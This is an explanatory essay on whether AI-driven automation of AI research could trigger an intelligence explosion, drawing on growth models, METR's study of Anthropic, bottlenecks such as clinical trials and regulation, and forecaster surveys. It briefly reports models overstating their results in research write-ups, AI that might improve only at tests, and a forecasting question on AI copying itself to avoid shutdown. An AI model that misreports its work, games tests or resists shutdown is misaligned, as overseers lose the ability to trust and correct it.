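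Human-level AI would be a much bigger step than one new human-level researcher because it could be copied. A company that trained one excellent automated researcher could have thousands with the same skills within hours, while a university needs years to train each new scientist. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions or billions of such copies, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence even if no single copy were above human level.

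### Would experiments hold everything back?

Researchers at AI companies test most ideas by training models, and they compete for chips to do it. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might have far more ideas than they could test.

Suppose the model is changed so that research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, making *R* the square root of the two multiplied together. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies *R* by only about 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, well above the central estimate.

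Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If training a model takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments would then grow in proportion to *S*, and the threshold would return to 1.

This reply works only if small experiments are informative. Some ideas help a small model but fail in a large one, and a company that finds a cheaper way to train usually trains a larger model. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models of the day, the number a company can run may hardly rise.

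Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tested whether automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis they could, because researchers and computing power substituted easily for each other. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the largest models, more researchers helped little without more computing power, so a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. The result therefore depends on whether the experiments that matter have to grow with the largest models. Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better, but nobody knows by how much.

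Training time is a separate limit, because training a new model can take months. If each run takes three months, a company can produce only four generations a year, however many researchers it has. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient training allows shorter runs. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let the company train the same model in nine days. It would have to give up some size for speed, but it might prefer ten quick improvements to one large one.

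Genewein and colleagues add that more chips would not solve the problem of measuring progress. Researchers have to know whether a change improved an AI, and nobody has a reliable way to measure general intelligence far above the human level. Progress is easier to measure in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. Without good tests, AI research that feeds on itself might stall, or might produce AI that is better only at the tests.

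### Harder ideas and Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. The hypothesis he attacks is that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A claim this strong needs very good evidence, and Thorstad finds that Chalmers and Nick Bostrom don't provide it.

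One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The standard evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that people have never been able to multiply researchers quickly, but might be able to with AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases 18-fold in about 15 months.

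The same evidence weakens the explosion argument less than it first appears to. Research effort rose 18-fold in a little over forty years, or about four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or more than twenty times in the same period. Even though ideas got harder to find, each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count, so *r* was about 5. In the US economy as a whole, doubling research inputs raises technology by only about 25%, an *r* of 0.32. AI software seems to lie between the two, so knowing that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether its *r* is above or below 1.

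Thorstad also argues that intelligence tends to rise much more slowly than the inputs to it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the performance of chess programs and weather forecasts has improved roughly linearly. If each doubling of *S* adds the same small amount of intelligence, even rapidly accelerating software progress might bring only steady gains in intelligence.

This is a serious objection to treating *S* as a measure of intelligence, although it depends partly on the units. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The size of AI's effects depends more on which tasks AI becomes able to do, and equal gains on a test can add almost nothing for years and then make a whole occupation's work possible. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a steady exponential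 rise in effective compute would bring linear or exponential gains in ability.

Thorstad's other reasons include bottlenecks and physical limits on resources. Genewein and colleagues largely agree about these, and expect any accelerating growth to level off in an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite. They don't know when that would happen. Growth could level off after a twofold improvement, which few people outside the industry would notice, or after a millionfold improvement, which would still produce superintelligence. Thorstad's critique is therefore strongest against forecasts of long acceleration, and weaker against Davidson and Houlden's estimate of three years of progress in one, which requires only a short burst.

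### Anthropic's speed-up

Until recently this debate had little direct evidence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published an unusually detailed study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

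They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

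METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They think factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

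These causes are hard to separate because test scores can accelerate without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem in steps. But companies had introduced these models by late 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes part of their effect.

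Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Salvaggio notes that the study appeared just before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and says METR has close ties to the industry. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

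In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, which would be an odd claim if it wanted to exaggerate the speed-up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

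Simpler measures can mislead in either direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that the figure still implies more than twice as much research per person, if each line is as good and as concise as before. For illustration, if coding has a weight of one third in research output and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives twice the output (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

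More productive staff don't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments may not keep up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI being as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely, but a real one would be reason to move forecasts to much earlier dates.

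### Google DeepMind and the test of invention

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's own index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

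Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the company's recent models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps to design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and fix faults. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

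The interview and the report can be reconciled. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to keep progress steady. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor, without pushing progress above its old trend. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the frequent releases don't prove fast progress. A less charitable explanation for the difference between the two sources is that Google wrote the October report to assess risk, while an interview is also a chance to promote a product.

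METR's result does not contradict Google's either, because Anthropic and Google may be progressing at different speeds. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which is roughly what a mixture of fast and steady companies would produce. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The companies also used different indexes, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap is real.

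AI has done worse on tests of original research than on tests of engineering. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one. In the study behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

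A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows a similar division. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that people invented a training method called Muon, which cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have since helped with some improvements. In a separate task, an AI system wrote chip code that ran over 15% faster than the best human version. Experts described its strategy as similar to that of the best human programmers, but "executed better".

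These findings fit METR's, which concern well-specified tasks. They also show that AI can't yet do much of the work needed for AI research to feed on itself. If choosing problems and inventing methods make up a quarter of the work in AI research, and AI can't yet help with them, making everything else instant would speed up research fourfold at most. This limit may not last. The contest and the two-paper study are small, Epoch AI tested only one invention, and the AI systems that found a smooth fluid flow with infinite speeds had to do more than routine engineering.

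A constant twofold speed-up would not be an explosion, since Anthropic would just make two years of progress at its old rate every year. Feedback would produce a speed-up that kept growing from one generation of models to the next, even after allowing for extra staff and chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to invent methods about as readily as it learned to write code, but inventing methods was its weakest ability in the October and July tests.

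## What would a superintelligence still be unable to speed up?

A superintelligence, however it was developed, might think of a cure for a disease in an afternoon, but patients would benefit only after someone had made the drug, tested it and won permission to sell it. How much changes in the first decade or so therefore depends on how long such steps take and whether better thinking can shorten them.

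### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. This treats intelligence the way economists treat labour, whose marginal return is the extra output an employer gets from one more worker when nothing else changes. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. Growth models also include such bottlenecks, but Amodei asks what they would be.

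Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. Together, they would probably outperform the tens of thousands of experts that Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence.

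He thinks the effect of a superintelligence would fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. It would be limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits ease over time. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and a superintelligence would have the same problem until it had helped to build a bigger accelerator.

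Amodei guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He believes that talent limits the number of these discoveries, because a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Many could also have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

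His list of likely results includes a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Achieving it in ten years would require progress about 15 times as fast as now, more than the tenfold speed-up he argues for.

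He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That trend is a poor guide, as he partly admits, because most of the gain came from preventing childhood deaths, and slowing ageing is a different problem.

### Experiments that take time

Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and trials in people often take years. A superintelligence could plan an experiment instantly and still have to wait for the result. If the next experiment depends on that result, the waits add up.

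If a discovery needs five year-long experiments in a row, no amount of intelligence can finish them in under five years unless it finds a way to skip or shorten some. But a thousand such projects could run in parallel and all finish in five years. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

The best reply to this limit is that many experiments are slow only because people lack better ones. A superintelligence might find a test on cells that replaces a test on animals, or learn more from the first round and so need fewer rounds. It might also invent drugs that work better. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with four times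 the effect needs about a sixteenth as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

Even a large effect is slow to confirm if it takes decades to appear. The obvious way to show that a treatment extends life to 150 is to wait, so Amodei concedes that researchers might develop one within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing that it works. A reliable early measure of ageing, such as a blood test, would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts how long people live.

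### A drug from hypothesis to patient

The table shows how long one successful drug spends in each stage. The durations are assumptions, chosen to add up to roughly the time a new drug takes now. In the middle column, the company's thinking, planning and paperwork become instant while everything else stays the same. In the last column, the drug is also very effective and regulators let stages overlap.

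| Months | Today | Instant thinking | Also a very effective drug and faster rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target and design a molecule | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| First trial in volunteers | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Trials in patients | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Manufacture and delivery | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total** | **156 (13 years)** | **96 (8 years)** | **30 (2.5 years)** |

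The first stage shrinks the most, because thinking accounts for 36 of its 48 months. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the whole process by only five of its 13 years. The changes in the last column save more time, but a superintelligence could make only some of them. It could design the better drug, but a government would have to change the rules.

The total in the last column also depends on patients improving quickly. It includes 12 months of patient trials, six to recruit people and six to follow them. If the drug prevents Alzheimer's disease and the benefit takes five years to show, the trials take 66 months and the total rises to seven years.

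These totals matter for Amodei's estimate because researchers learn from each generation of drugs before they design the next. If each generation takes 13 years, a century has room for seven in a row. A decade has room for four at 2.5 years each, but only one at eight years. So a century of medical progress in a decade is plausible only if trials become much faster. Amodei's case is stronger for laboratory tools such as microscopes and gene editing, which scientists can use without testing them on patients first.

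The table leaves out failure rates, and intelligence may help most by lowering them. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better design raised that to five in ten, the same number of drugs entering trials would lead to five times as many approvals, even if none came any sooner.

### Untested hypotheses

As AI makes it easier to come up with ideas, the bottleneck in any field that relies on experiments can move to later stages of research, such as testing.

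Research could keep speeding up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grew. A laboratory that has 20 new ideas a month and can test ten adds ten to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by 30 a month, and the laboratory still tests ten. But if AI also helps it pick ideas that are twice as likely to work, it will make twice as many discoveries with the same number of experiments.

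AI that runs laboratories could also test more ideas, which would shift the bottleneck again, perhaps to the supply of equipment or patients. Genewein and colleagues note that mental tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks too, increasing the pressure to automate them.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, a forecast that starts with half the error stays useful for one more day. Cutting the starting error a thousandfold adds only about 10 days, and a millionfold about 20. Amodei concludes that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now.

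Even a small increase in how far ahead we can predict can be valuable. Weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a three-day forecast now is roughly as good as a two-day forecast was ten years ago. That extra day can give a city time to evacuate before a hurricane. Forecasters made this gain without a superintelligence, which suggests that they had not yet reached the limit set by chaos.

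People can also cope with unpredictability without predicting better. They can build houses that survive any likely storm, or correct errors as they arise. Some fighter jets are so unstable that no pilot could hold them steady, but their computers can, with dozens of small corrections a second. So although chaos firmly limits long-range prediction, it limits what people can achieve less strictly.

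The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from weather to politics. They predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people, because chance plays a large part in them and good teams are already close to the best possible accuracy. Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so we have no reason to think they are near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they mean people with training, data and simple software, whose ability depends little on evolution. Forecasting contests between AI and such teams can settle this, as long as the teams don't copy the AI's answers.

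### Problems that are hard to compute

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. If every extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, quoted by the essayist Gwern, argues that because of such problems, people working on the hardest ones need never fear running out of work.

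This argument's weak point is that the same mathematics applies to people. If no computer can solve a problem in the lifetime of the universe, no person can either. Most practical problems also don't need a perfect answer in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many points is a famous hard problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points that is provably the shortest. Delivery companies do well with routes that are close to the shortest.

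Theorists have proved some limits on computation but only assume others. One common assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. Even if the hypothesis is false, large puzzles of this kind could still take too long to solve. But a superintelligence might find that some problems whose difficulty people rely on, including in cryptography, are easier than they thought.

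A related claim is that intelligence has a ceiling. On the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, any further improvement is tiny. Chollet accepts that individual people fall short of that limit, and that machines will have other advantages. Those advantages could be enough for very large effects. For example, a million machines that each think as well as the best scientist, but 50 times as fast, would do the thinking of 50 million such scientists.

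### Materials, energy and construction

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Software can spread round the world in a day, but a power station needs steel, concrete, skilled workers and a grid connection. However clever the engineer, ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength.

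The laws of physics also set absolute limits, but current technology is far from most of them. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern AI chip uses more than a hundred million times that much energy for each arithmetic operation. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

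Construction also takes much longer than it physically has to. Builders put up the Empire State Building in about 410 days in 1930 and 1931, with far worse tools than today's. Many modern projects spend longer than that waiting for permits, parts or workers. A superintelligence could shorten some of these waits by planning better, and robots could relieve a shortage of workers.

The most ambitious reply is that robots could build more robots. If a set of factories and robots could copy itself completely in a year, including its mines, power supply and chips, its capacity would double every year and grow a thousandfold in ten. If copying took three months, the same growth would take two and a half years. But the copying time can't be shorter than the time needed to build the slowest essential part, and a chip factory alone now takes years to build. No factory has yet come close to copying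 itself fully, so any estimate of the copying time is largely a guess. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics out of their forecasts, though they note that the size and form of the machines through which AI acts will matter greatly.

### Law, trust and habit

Kapoor and Narayanan make the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that will spread through society over decades, at a pace that people and institutions largely set. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

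They separate steps that forecasts of rapid change often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adjust. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan gave examples from programming, where language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Early adopters use the editors to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean that everyone has highly personalised software.

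A breakthrough in invention does not by itself speed up the later steps. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess within a few hours because it could practise against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Showing that a machine is safe also takes time, however intelligent the machine is. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its self-driving cars are no more dangerous than that, a company would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to drive that far. A fleet of 100,000 cars would take about three weeks, but few governments would allow so many on the road before seeing the evidence.

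Kapoor and Narayanan add that caution is often justified. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

A superintelligence would presumably not make that mistake, so the example is better evidence about present AI than about superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues report the stronger form of this objection, which is that highly capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up its own use, so the history of less capable technologies would no longer be a guide. Commercial and military rivals would also press one another to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI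 As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

That objection works well for problems of skill and effort, because a brilliant, patient and cheap new employee is easier to take on than a new computer system. It works less well where someone can say no. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, although everyone can see the enormous cost of not modernising it. More intelligence would not remove the need for officials and lawmakers to agree. Organised opposition to AI could also slow its use, however well it worked.

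How quickly people have adopted AI so far is disputed. People who expect rapid diffusion often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The guide replies that it apparently had only 200 million a year later, and that trying a product is not the same as changing how one works. It also reports that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

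But the guide also reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 switches to a reasoning model automatically when a question needs one. So some barriers to diffusion are just bad product design, which a superintelligence could fix very quickly.

### Is "superintelligence" the wrong idea?

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the premise of this discussion. They argue that intelligence has no single scale, and that what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Because people owe their power far more to knowledge and tools than to biology, they think it is more useful to compare AI with people who use AI than with people on their own. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use it. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a human partner can do little better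 than accept the machine's move, but expect few real tasks to be like that.

This argument is more relevant to who will be in control than to how much will change. One could describe the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as the work of a superhuman machine or of OpenAI's staff using a very good tool. Either way, it came decades before AI researchers had expected it, and a drug designed by the same AI agents would still need testing.

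In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their view to AI that improves itself. They write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, because they think many of the limits *should* stay outside AI's reach. Their view is therefore hard to score as a forecast, since it could fail simply because people chose to remove the limits.

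Amodei's position has also stayed much the same. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats the definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay word for word, this time to describe the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. He expects the same systems to bring both large benefits and large risks.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued again that building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation will slow AI's effect on the economy. They made an exception for misuse. A criminal can use AI to break into a company's computers without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator, which the company itself may have to do before it benefits from AI.

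## Where do experts who expect small and large effects part ways?

Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan all expect regulation and habit to slow AI down, but they disagree greatly about how much AI will change the world within a decade. People can disagree this much because they expect AI to have different abilities, or because they expect the same abilities to have different effects. Several researchers have designed studies to tell the two explanations apart.

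### Faster progress, disputed consequences

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and what would happen to society if it did. The two organizations measured progress by growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency). They counted progress as having tripled in speed if, in some two-year period before 2029, AI advanced as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

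The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The gap nearly closed, to 20.5% versus 18%, when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the figures rose by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher.

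The written explanations suggest that the two groups were partly imagining different AI systems. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

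These results all come from 18 people. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group does not represent AI experts in general. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so it could change a lot if one or two people changed their minds. On several questions, participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. The pilot is a good reason to ask larger groups the same questions, but its results don't show what most experts think.

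### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Participants read, made forecasts and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

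They were debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, but many of their reasons concerned how fast and how much AI would change the world.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
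| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither side changed its forecasts much, and many of those who did change theirs did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

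The two groups gave almost the same forecast for very capable AI by 2100, but their dates for AI taking over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. They may also have expected superintelligence to come much later than AI that surpasses people at most mental work. The institute lists this as an open question, so the 405-year gap can't be attributed entirely to disagreement about what a superintelligence would do.

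The thousand-year forecasts were closer because they covered more outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low wellbeing, and allowed time for slow changes. The worried group thought most of the danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. A 30% risk spread perfectly evenly over a thousand years would put only about 2% before 2100.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A discovery with a one-in-ten chance of happening would have about the same average effect if it halved the gap when it happened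 and changed nothing when it didn't.

The two groups also differed on what evidence would most change their views. The worried group cared most about progress in aligning AI with human goals, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence about AI's near-term economic effects, and most measures of its abilities, would have done little to change either group's views. One of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

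### Why arguments rarely work

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, debate also failed to narrow a disagreement about the size of AI's effects. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median expert began at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%. After months of exchanging arguments, with rewards for predicting the other side's answers, the median expert was still at 25% and the median superforecaster had fallen to 2.5%.

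These figures come from Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by the economist Matt Clancy, who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth. Clancy debated the subject with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023, and he finds both camps still using the same arguments three years later. He thinks this is because the arguments are weak, so people sensibly stay close to the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Jones and Tonetti's growth model, for example, produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and infinite income under others, so it gives neither camp much reason to change its view.

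Weak evidence can widen disagreement between reasonable people. Suppose a new finding is twice as likely in a world heading for 15% growth as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, a superforecaster who starts at 2.5% should rise to about 5%, and an expert who starts at 25% should rise to 40%. The gap grows from 22.5 points to 35. A finding a hundred times as likely in the fast-growing world would take them to 72% and 97%, so both would think 15% growth likely, though they would still be 25 points apart.

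Clancy's account fits the experts better than the superforecasters, who halved their estimate after hearing the case for a higher one. They also read each other's arguments, which may have strengthened a view most of them already held.

### Abilities or effects?

Published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In 2025 Tom Cunningham sorted such forecasts into two groups. Nearly all the economists and official institutions expected AI to add less than 3% a year, while the "AI insiders" expected much more. He attributed the gap mostly to different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

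Comparing published forecasts tends to suggest that experts disagree mainly about how capable AI will be, because each forecaster chooses which AI to write about. Acemoglu's very low estimate concerned AI like the models of 2023, while the highest estimates concern machines that can replace nearly every worker. Karger and colleagues described the same AI to everyone, and their variance decomposition showed that economists disagreed mainly about AI's effects.

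Anthropic's survey seems to support Cunningham. In August 2026 Sacher and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's staff mostly the same questions. Park summarises the results in Korean in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. But employed US adults expected that by 2030 it would be able to do 28% of their own work on average, while the staff expected 75%. Both groups linked automation of their own work to unemployment in much the same way, so Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups probably do not have different theories of the labour market.

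The similar pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who is pessimistic about AI in general might give high answers to both questions without having any theory of how automation causes unemployment. The survey also compared staff with the public, not with economists. And two people who agree about unemployment may still disagree about growth.

Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. The median answers implied US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Because everyone's answers went through the same model, this comparison leaves out most disagreement about how an economy would respond to the same AI. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.4%. So the 5.4% is the model's calculation from the public's beliefs about AI, and few members of the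 public would give that figure themselves. People may not have worked out what their beliefs imply, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

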